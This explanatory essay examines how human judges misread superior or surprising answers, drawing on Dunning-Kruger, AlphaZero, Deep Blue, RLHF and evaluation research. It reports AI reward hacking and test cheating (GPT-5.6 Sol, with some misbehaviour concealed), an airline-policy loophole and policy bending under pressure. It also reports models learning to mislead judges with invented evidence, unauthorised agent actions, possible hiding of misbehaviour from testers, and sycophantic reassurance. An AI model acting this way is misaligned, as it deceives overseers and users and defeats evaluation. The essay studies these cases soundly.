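Psychologists have found something similar when people judge each other. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and unaware of it*, argue that people who lack a skill often can't recognise it in themselves or others. For example, judging whether a sentence is grammatical takes the same knowledge as writing a grammatical one.

In their third study, students took a grammar test and estimated what percentage of their peers they had beaten. Several weeks later, the students in the top and bottom quarters came back and graded the tests of five other people. Then they rated themselves again. The top students graded the tests much more accurately than the bottom students did. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reports how the self-ratings changed:

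| Average estimate of the percentage of peers beaten | Before grading | After grading |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter, grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Bottom quarter, test score | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Top quarter, grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Top quarter, test score | 69.5 | 79.7 |

Students in the bottom quarter beat only about 12% of their peers on average, so the other tests should have surprised most of them. But their estimates barely moved, and neither change was statistically significant. The top students had assumed that others found the test as easy as they did, and raised their estimates when they saw this was wrong. Dunning cites a similar result for medical students who watched videos of each other conducting interviews.

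Critics have raised several statistical objections to this line of research:

- People picked for an extreme score on one measure will usually be less extreme on any other, so some of the overestimation would appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own ability.
- Scientific American argues that percentiles exaggerate the error. Someone in the bottom quarter beats 12.5% of people on average, so a guess of 62% counts as a mistake of 49.5 points.
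- Burson, Larrick and Klayman found that on difficult tasks the strongest performers can be the ones who misjudge their rank the most.

Dunning replies that correcting for unreliable tests makes little difference, and that weak students also overestimate their raw scores, by nearly 30% on one exam. He thinks the difficult tasks were unrepresentative because they were mostly trivia questions, where people can tell when they don't know the answer.

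These objections are mainly about how people rate themselves, so they do less to weaken the finding that weak students graded other people's tests badly. But the top students were mostly grading tests worse than their own, so their success doesn't show that they would have recognised a test better than their own.

Dunning and his colleague Jeremy Cone call the difficulty of recognising superior knowledge the "Cassandra quandary", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. People can often tell when someone knows much less than they do, but have more trouble telling when someone knows much more. The student who marked three papers against her own answers had this problem. *On Identifying Human Capital*, a review of such research, concludes that most people fail to recognise superior ideas and genius in others. The review relies mostly on work that builds on the 1999 paper, so it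 shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Complete beginners may be safer judges than people who know a little. Dunning points out that hardly anyone would volunteer to perform heart surgery on a friend, but many football fans think they could manage the team. The fans know enough to form an opinion but not enough to see its flaws. Someone who had never played Go would not have thought move 37 was a mistake.

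People do recognise better answers when they are easy to check. In another experiment that Dunning describes, people looked for words in grids of letters. They thought they had missed 18 words on average, but they had missed 154. When they saw the full list, they lowered their opinion of their own ability. Anyone who can spell can confirm that a word is in the grid, but a student with poor grammar has no similar way to confirm that a sentence is correct.

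### Expecting a win without expecting the moves

A judge might instead rely on what they know about whoever produced the answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, pointed out in 2008 that you can be confident a much stronger chess player will win even if you can't predict their moves. If you could predict all of them, you could play just as well. Your confidence comes from knowing what the player is trying to do and how good they are at it. So a surprising move is not, by itself, a reason to expect the player to lose.

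This helps very little if the judge sees only the moves. A beginner's moves can be as hard to predict as a master's, and Yudkowsky's argument starts from the player's strength, which this judge doesn't know. It helps much more if the judge also knows the player's track record. Suppose a commentator objects to 90% of a player's mistakes and 5% of the player's good moves. If 30% of the player's moves are mistakes, 89% of the objections will be right, but if only 2% are mistakes, 27% of the objections will be right.

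Before move 37, AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui and won the first game against Lee. The commentators therefore had some reason to doubt their first reaction, although a record against two opponents is short. Even with the stronger player in the example, more than a quarter of the objections are correct, so ignoring them all would be a mistake. A good average record is also weak evidence of how a system will handle rare situations. AlphaGo, for example, responded badly to Lee's move 78.

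### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Another option is to improve the judge. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach four of the world's best chess players ideas from AlphaZero, a program stronger than any of them. AlphaZero is a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone, by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

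Schut and colleagues first had to find ideas worth teaching. AlphaZero's neural network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, *z*. When AlphaZero searches ahead, it selects one line of play over the others. The researchers looked for weights, *v*, that made the weighted sum *v*·*z* higher along the selected line than along the rejected ones. Such a sum could measure how strongly a useful idea is present in a position. They kept the total size of the weights as small as possible so that each idea would depend on only a few of the numbers.

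They then kept an idea only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the ideas. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not explain those ideas consistently better than human games did. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 ideas would survive both filters.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles on each of three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

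| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

(The 2025 paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 better than the 7 of 15 it prints.)

Together they went from 13 correct answers to 24, or from a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half. Performance improved on 8 of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for 13 whole numbers that add up to 11 and include three zeros and two negative numbers. The gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck alone.

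In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then planned to retreat it to that square. This looks pointless, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

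The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles, or from learning that the correct answer was usually strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think top players are less prone to it because they look for unusual moves anyway. A judge who had learned only to choose the strange move would do badly almost anywhere outside a set of puzzles that all have brilliant solutions.

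The results may also understate how well the players could recognise AlphaZero's ideas. Schut and colleagues noticed that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. In one position, AlphaZero was a pawn down and advanced a pawn to gain space. A grandmaster who had just studied the same idea rejected the move because Black could hold on to the extra pawn. AlphaZero had calculated that keeping the extra pawn would leave Black's rook badly placed.

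A player may sometimes be right to reject AlphaZero's choice. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent, never gets tired and gains nothing by winning quickly. People often prefer a slightly weaker move that leads to a simpler position, because they are less likely to make a mistake afterwards. The best move for AlphaZero could therefore be a poor one for a person who has to finish the game without its help.

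## Good answers taken for cheating or malice

A judge can see that an answer is excellent and still reject it because they think the system must have cheated. In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. He recognised that some of its moves were very good, but he thought they were too good for a computer and suspected that a person had helped.

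### Kasparov and Deep Blue

Kasparov won the first game and lost the second the next day. According to The Independent, Deep Blue could have brought its queen forward with a big advantage at move 36 of that game, but it exchanged pawns and made a quiet bishop move instead. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, an essay from later that month, Kasparov wrote that the machine had turned down a "decisive short-term advantage" and shown "a very human sense of danger".

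Asked after the third game whether he suspected human intervention, Kasparov compared the moves to Diego Maradona's illegal goal at the 1986 football World Cup, which Maradona had credited to "the hand of God", Chabris reports in *Brave New Chess World*. Kasparov later demanded that the arbiter seal the computer's logs of its calculations. The official appeals committee and almost all independent observers concluded that nobody had cheated. Kasparov received the log of game 2 after the match, but his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. Twenty years later, Kasparov was still setting out his suspicions in a book, according to strategy+business' *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*.

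Kasparov resigned game 2, and a spectator on the internet then pointed out that he could have forced a draw. He could have moved his queen to e3, let White take a bishop, and replied with a quiet rook move. The Independent explains that his queen would then either win the bishop back or check the white king for ever. Deep Blue had missed this too. Kasparov wrote that he had "trusted the machine's calculations" and assumed it would not overlook such a draw. So he trusted the computer not to blunder in the same game in which he thought it was too weak to have found its best moves.

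These events are well documented, because Kasparov and Chabris both described them in print that month. It is less certain that the final position was a draw. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* calls it "possibly drawn", and a participant in *Deep Blue*, a later chess-programming forum discussion, cites computer analysis that gives White practical winning chances.

The evidence for a well-known story about game 1 is weaker. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that the program was losing near the end of the game and was about to play a move that would have prolonged it, but switched at the last second to a completely different one. Campbell had earlier described this to the writer Nate Silver in an interview for a book. According to the journalist Klint Finley's summary of that interview, a bug left the program unable to choose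 a move, so it picked one at random. Silver argues that Kasparov mistook the strange move for a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence.

Campbell was there, so his account of the bug is credible, even though it became public fifteen years after the match. The claim about what Kasparov thought is more doubtful. Kasparov wrote in his essay that his strategy "worked perfectly" in game 1, and blamed game 2 for his loss of concentration. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, who retells Silver's argument, adds that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov's play. Some retellings seem to mix up the two games. Finley links the bug to a move that grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praised for "defending while ahead", but Deep Blue was far behind at the end of game 1.

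### Why ability can look like cheating

Unexpected ability and misconduct look alike to a judge because both reach the goal in a way nobody foresaw. Kasparov said that Deep Blue "makes decisions that still cannot be made by any computer". Human help would have been the obvious explanation if no computer could make those decisions, but his idea of what computers could do was out of date.

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 1% chance that the other side is cheating, and that a cheat would certainly succeed. If the judge also thinks an honest system has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, then a success makes cheating 91% likely. If an honest system's chance is really 1 in 10, a success makes cheating only 9% likely. The judge's initial suspicion is the same in both cases, so underestimating the system's ability is enough to produce a false accusation. Overestimating it lets real cheating pass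 as skill.

Kasparov could not settle the matter without seeing how Deep Blue had chosen its moves, and he complained in his essay that he still had not received the complete printouts he had asked for. IBM might have ended much of the dispute by publishing them during the match, but Kasparov could then have used them to prepare for the remaining games.

### A way round an airline's rule

The dispute over Deep Blue was about whether it had received secret human help, which everyone agreed would have been cheating. With AI systems, people can disagree about whether something was cheating even when they agree on exactly what happened.

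Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model it released in November 2025, on τ²-bench, from the company Sierra. In this test, a model plays a customer service agent and has to follow a written policy. In one scenario, an airline customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, and the scoring rules require the model to refuse. But the policy also says that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Claude therefore proposed upgrading the customer to a more expensive cabin first and then changing the flights, which the policy allows for other cabins. The test scored this as a failure.

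Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". Anthropic's technical report on the same model is more critical, describing the upgrade as a permitted path to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and saying that the model followed the letter of its instructions but not the spirit. The model also found that it could get round the rule by cancelling the booking and making a new one.

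There is a good case for the favourable reading. The policy allows each step. An airline probably sells cheap tickets that can't be changed so that it can charge extra for flexibility, and a customer who upgrades has paid that extra. Both the customer and the airline might thank a human agent who suggested this.

But the scoring rules show that whoever wrote the scenario wanted a refusal. The words "without changing the flights" could also mean that customers are not allowed to combine the two kinds of change. Anthropic reports that the sequence could end with a move back down to a cheaper cabin. If the airline refunds the difference, the customer gets a flexible ticket at the basic price, so the rule has no effect.

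The upgrade alone therefore seems like a fair solution, while an upgrade followed by a refunded downgrade looks like evasion. The airline can't settle the question because it exists only in a test.

Anthropic also tried a clearer policy, which said the aim was to prevent any path to a change. The model then stopped using the loophole, which suggests that it would respect a rule without a gap. Any judge who suspects a model of cheating can likewise state the rule more clearly and see whether the behaviour stops.

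The dispute also affected the scores. On the original airline test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70%. After Anthropic corrected the test, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%. Anthropic fixed several faults at once, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Anthropic was also correcting a test of its own models, though it sent the corrections to the test's authors. It advises against using the airline test to compare models.

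A real airline would still want to know how readily a model bends its rules. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined an older version of the airline test, in which some simulated customers press for exceptions. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored roughly the same, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to let a customer talk it into breaking the policy, for example by giving an improper refund.

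### Three time horizons for one model

An estimate of a model's ability can change by a factor of more than 20 depending on what counts as cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long people take to do it.

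In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate from these tests depended on how it treated those attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
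|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its 50% horizon must be shorter than these tasks. If the tester counts cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon must be longer. If the tester leaves out the four attempts, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only six attempts.

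The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

Each way of counting also makes an assumption that may be wrong. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, when it may have found a quicker way. Counting it as success treats skill at exploiting a test as skill at the task. Excluding those attempts assumes the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, which seems unlikely.

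METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other test results, which OpenAI had shared, and from the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

Repairing the tasks and running them again would be more informative. It would show whether the model could have solved them honestly all along or the cheating had hidden a lack of ability. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful testers can't foresee every shortcut.

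### Telling ingenuity from reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Four questions help distinguish it from an ingenious solution.

| Question | The airline upgrade | GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Was the route allowed? | Yes, by the wording of the policy | No, by METR's definition |
| Would the person who set the task accept it on seeing it? | Disputed: the scoring rules required a refusal | No |
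| Did the system disclose it? | The plan was in reasoning that Anthropic could read | Not reliably: METR noted that the model concealed some misbehaviour |
| Does the result hold outside the test? | Yes, at an airline with the same policy | No, where the route depended on a flaw in the test |

The instructions may permit a route that looks like a violation, so someone has to read them in full to answer the first question. METR thinks the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often models cheat, so some attempts to cheat may reflect unclear rules.

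The second question is about the person who set the task, who is easy to forget when someone else benefits. The airline's customer would be delighted with the upgrade, but the airline wrote the rule. It also helps to ask before revealing whether the route succeeded, since people may forgive a shortcut that gave them what they wanted.

Disclosure is often the easiest of the four to check. A system that explains an unusual method gives the judge a chance to reject it. Failure to disclose is weaker evidence, since a system may leave out a step only because nobody asked about it.

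Some people would reject the fourth question, taking the view that Kirgis and colleagues describe as "a win is a win". To them, success by an unforeseen shortcut is a sign of ability, and testers shouldn't dictate the method. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a test is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the success would survive a small change in the conditions. Both sides have a point. Finding a flaw in a test takes skill, and a company that worries about computer security should want to know about it. But writing good software is a different skill, so a score that combines the two is a poor guide to either.

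To answer these questions, a judge usually needs a log of what the system did as well as its final answer. Logs can run to millions of words, so testers often ask another AI to read them, and that AI may be wrong too. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one kind of behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the whole task. This seems right for obvious violations but is less convincing for the airline upgrade, where people who have read the same few lines of reasoning can still disagree.

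### When suspicion is reasonable

AI agents took unauthorised actions against real computer systems in 2026, so testers are sensible to investigate a surprising success. A system may also deliberately perform below its ability, and a judge can easily mistake this for mediocrity.

How suspicious a judge should be depends on how the verdict will be used. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for agents that delete databases. Such events are rare, and a person can check each alarm by hand, so the search should miss as few as possible, even if it raises many false alarms. False alarms matter more when estimating ability, because marking honest successes as cheating makes a model look weaker than it is. That could be a serious mistake for a company that wants to know whether the model is becoming dangerous.

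A clean record may not be enough to clear a system either. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It argues that outside tests before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour well, and that telling them apart takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

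### Facebook's negotiating bots

Sometimes people suspect malice when a system has done nothing harmful. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to negotiate how to divide a few books, hats and balls. When two of the bots practised against each other, their messages drifted from normal English into strings of repeated words. The training rewarded them for getting a good deal but not for keeping their English readable. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language closer to English.

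That summer, news stories reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented a secret language, and some suggested that the researchers had panicked. The bots had produced strange messages and the researchers changed the experiment, but neither fact was evidence of a plot or a panic. The four questions would have helped. No rule required normal English, the researchers could read every message, and they rejected the result because it was useless for talking to people.

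The concern behind the headlines was reasonable, because agents are hard to supervise when nobody can understand their messages. The stakes were low in this case because the agents were dividing up imaginary hats, but the problem would matter a great deal if agents controlled something important.

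## What persuades human judges besides quality

People who can't tell how good an answer is often judge it by how well it is written, how long it is, how confident it sounds, whether it agrees with them, or whose name is on it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbots' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which can hide factual errors.

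These habits make some sense. Suppose 80% of good reports by human authors are well written, but only 30% of bad ones. Good writing then multiplies the odds that a report is good by 2.7, so a reader who thought a report had a 50% chance of being good should raise that to 73% on seeing that it is well written. If an AI model writes good and bad reports equally well, the chance should stay at 50%, and a reader who still raises it to 73% is overestimating it.

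People made similar mistakes long before modern AI. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who did not know the answer, and found that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who did. These questioners unintentionally changed their posture slightly when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping.

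ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, matched patterns in what people typed and replied from templates (*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, 2023). It could imitate a psychotherapist this way, and people credited it with humanlike qualities it lacked. Researchers call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

### Longer and more confident explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how an explanation affects trust in an answer. They showed 301 people answers that AI models had given to exam or trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

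In the first experiment, the models explained their answers in their usual way. Given one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities favoured the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about which answers might be wrong, but readers could get little of it from the explanations.

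In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People became more confident as the explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest version, a difference that could be due to chance.

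People also trusted a model much more when it said "I am sure" than when it said "I am not sure", which is reasonable if the wording is accurate. To estimate how much accurate wording could help, the researchers kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in those cases, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, presumably because someone who suspects an error still has to find the right answer. Across the exam questions, people who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

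### Training a model on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, the first model may learn to produce more of them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about long texts and with programming problems. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers about texts, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

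| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts, rewarded by a model of chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Texts, rewarded by a model of people's ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

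The share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought all three models had improved. In the second row, judges choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The wrong answers had become harder to recognise. Before training, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case, a model supported a wrong answer about academic journals with made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

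The programs show how this can happen without any intention to deceive. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, its wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote. One passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but often failed the judge's first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain their extra errors.

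When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not this kind of training itself.

The judges of the text questions had three minutes each, although the passages would take about a quarter of an hour to read. With more time they would probably have caught more errors, especially invented quotations, but people who rate chatbots often spend even less time. A debate could also help, since an opponent could point out such errors. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and no one seems to have published a repeat with the much stronger models of 2026. A stronger model would be wrong less often, but its remaining errors might be harder to catch.

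### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts can make the same mistake when they judge a proposal before anyone has tested it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked more than 100 researchers in language technology to write new research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible than the human ones.

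In a second experiment, reported in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each from the first experiment to carry out. The AI had produced 24 of these ideas and people had produced 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

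| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 ideas, these final differences could be due to chance. We can safely conclude only that the AI's early lead disappeared, not that its ideas were worse.

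Reviewers of the original proposals often had to assume that the method would work, and they could be impressed by plans that were too expensive. For example, one of the AI's ideas promised ratings by native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The executed project used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the AI's ideas and none of the human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. But when Si and colleagues left out those six, scores for the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

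The people who carried out the AI's ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, while the other group spent 113. This could explain part of the drop, although reviewers thought both groups had followed the original ideas equally closely and written equally good code.

The 2025 experiment used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Zhong, Xu and colleagues ran a related test in *IdeaTaste* (2026) with six models, four of them from 2026, though most were smaller, cheaper ones. Eleven reviewers compared 96 AI proposals with 96 papers published in 2026. On a 0 to 100 scale, the AI proposals trailed the papers slightly on presentation (58 to 62) and much more on expected success (50 to 71). Proposals from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on presentation, soundness and contribution, but not on expected success.

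These reviewers, unlike those in the 2024 experiment, didn't prefer the AI's ideas at first sight. That may be because the human ideas were stronger this time. Researchers had already turned them into papers, whereas the human ideas in 2024 were untested. Nobody carried out the AI proposals, so the test can't show whether the reviewers were right about them. For 86% of the AI proposals, the reviewers guessed that an AI was the source, which could also have lowered the scores.

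### The same work with an AI label

Many experiments have found that people think less of a work if they believe an AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which people saw identical paintings with different labels. People liked a painting less, and thought it less beautiful, profound or valuable, when it was labelled as AI-made. In one experiment this happened even though participants said they could not tell the human and AI works apart.

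Recent results on writing are mixed. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found that people favoured writing labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, while AI models acting as judges favoured it by 34.3 points. The bias also appeared when 14 models judged one another's writing.

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words, labelled as written by a human, written by an AI or with no author. The label had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality, or on whether readers would recommend the story, but it strongly affected how long they thought it had taken to write.

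These two results may be compatible. If a third of the readers saw each label, each group had about 85 readers. More than half the time, an experiment of that size would miss an effect as small as the one Haverals found in people. Stories this short may also give readers little reason to care who wrote them. Label effects seem to have persisted into 2025, but by 2026 they were too small to appear in every experiment.

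The effect of a label also depends on what surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers trusted a profile less when it was labelled AI-written, but only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. In other research, putting warnings on some items made the others seem more credible. Labelling only some AI-made work could therefore lead people to trust unlabelled work too much.

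It can be reasonable to rate work lower because AI made it. Someone who values a poem as one person's account of grief has learned something relevant if they find out that no one was grieving. But an AI label has no bearing on whether an argument is valid or a program works, so anyone judging those should remove the label before reading.

### Liking a work and believing a person made it

When work is unlabelled, people tend to assume a human made the pieces they like. Chen and colleagues analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-made. The organiser had included 26 AI pictures, leaving out any with obvious faults. Participants thought a human had made their own favourite 77% of the time, while others thought so about the same pictures only 55% of the time.

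This did not make people better at telling human work from AI work. They recognised human-made favourites as human 87% of the time, compared with 65% for other people looking at the same pictures, but they also mistook AI-made favourites for human work 68% of the time, compared with 46%. Both figures were 22 points higher, so the gain in accuracy on human pictures was offset by an equal loss on AI pictures.

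Even people who strongly disliked AI art mistook it for human work. Among the 1,106 respondents with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of them thought a person had made it. Someone can consistently dislike most AI art and still love one picture. But these respondents usually credited the good AI art they saw to a human, so it did little to change their opinion.

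Porter and Machery found something similar with poetry in 2024. Their participants rated ten poems, five by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson and five by ChatGPT 3.5. According to Chen and colleagues, readers rated the AI poems higher than the famous poets' poems and more often thought a human had written them. Among readers who knew nothing about the authors, each extra point out of 7 for quality made a reader 11.5 percentage points more likely to think a human wrote the poem.

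Porter and Machery suggest that readers treat their own preference as evidence of a human author. That would be sensible if AI poems were usually worse, but in this experiment it misled them. People may also enjoy a poem more if they already suspect that a person wrote it. The poetry readers rated the poems before guessing the author, and the picture judges chose their favourites after guessing, so the link does not depend on which question comes first. Neither experiment shows whether liking a work makes people think a human made it, or the reverse.

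Other participants in the poetry experiment were told who had supposedly written the poems. Their ratings of poems labelled human and poems labelled AI-made differed by about as much as the first group's ratings of poems they believed were human and poems they believed were AI-made. But the human label also named a known poet, so part of its effect may have come from the poet's reputation.

### Passing for human

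In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this test 1,023 times, for up to five minutes each. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

| System | Instructions | How often judges picked it as the human |
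|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Play a particular character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Convince the judge that you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the judge that you are human | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the judge that you are human | 21% |

The character was a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, wrote very short messages and did not know much about the world. Playing this character doubled GPT-4.5's success, although the model was the same and had no new knowledge. GPT-4o and the template-based ELIZA had the lowest scores, which were about equal. GPT-4o could write programs and answer exam questions, so the test was clearly not measuring that kind of ability.

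The judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61%, and they most often justified their verdicts by the style of the messages. One of the most reliable reasons for choosing a witness as the human was that the witness did not know something an AI would know. To pass, a system therefore has to hide some of its abilities. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

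Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system seems, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass. They argue that GPT-4.5 can't have succeeded by superficial tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than the real person in the other conversation. This is a fair point about its skill at imitation, which matters to anyone worried about fraud, but it is little evidence of whether the model can prove a theorem or diagnose an illness.

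### Two kinds of false breakthrough

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published, which was useful because mathematicians had overlooked those papers.

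Checking the proofs, even in Lean, would not have exposed this mistake, because a correct proof need not be new. Someone has to search the literature to find out whether it is, and people had relied on the word "open" on a respected website instead.

Other people have come to believe in discoveries that were entirely wrong. In August 2025 the New York Times described a Canadian man who spent three weeks discussing what he thought was a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT. He repeatedly asked whether the idea was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in it after he described it to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that the idea was very unlikely to be true.

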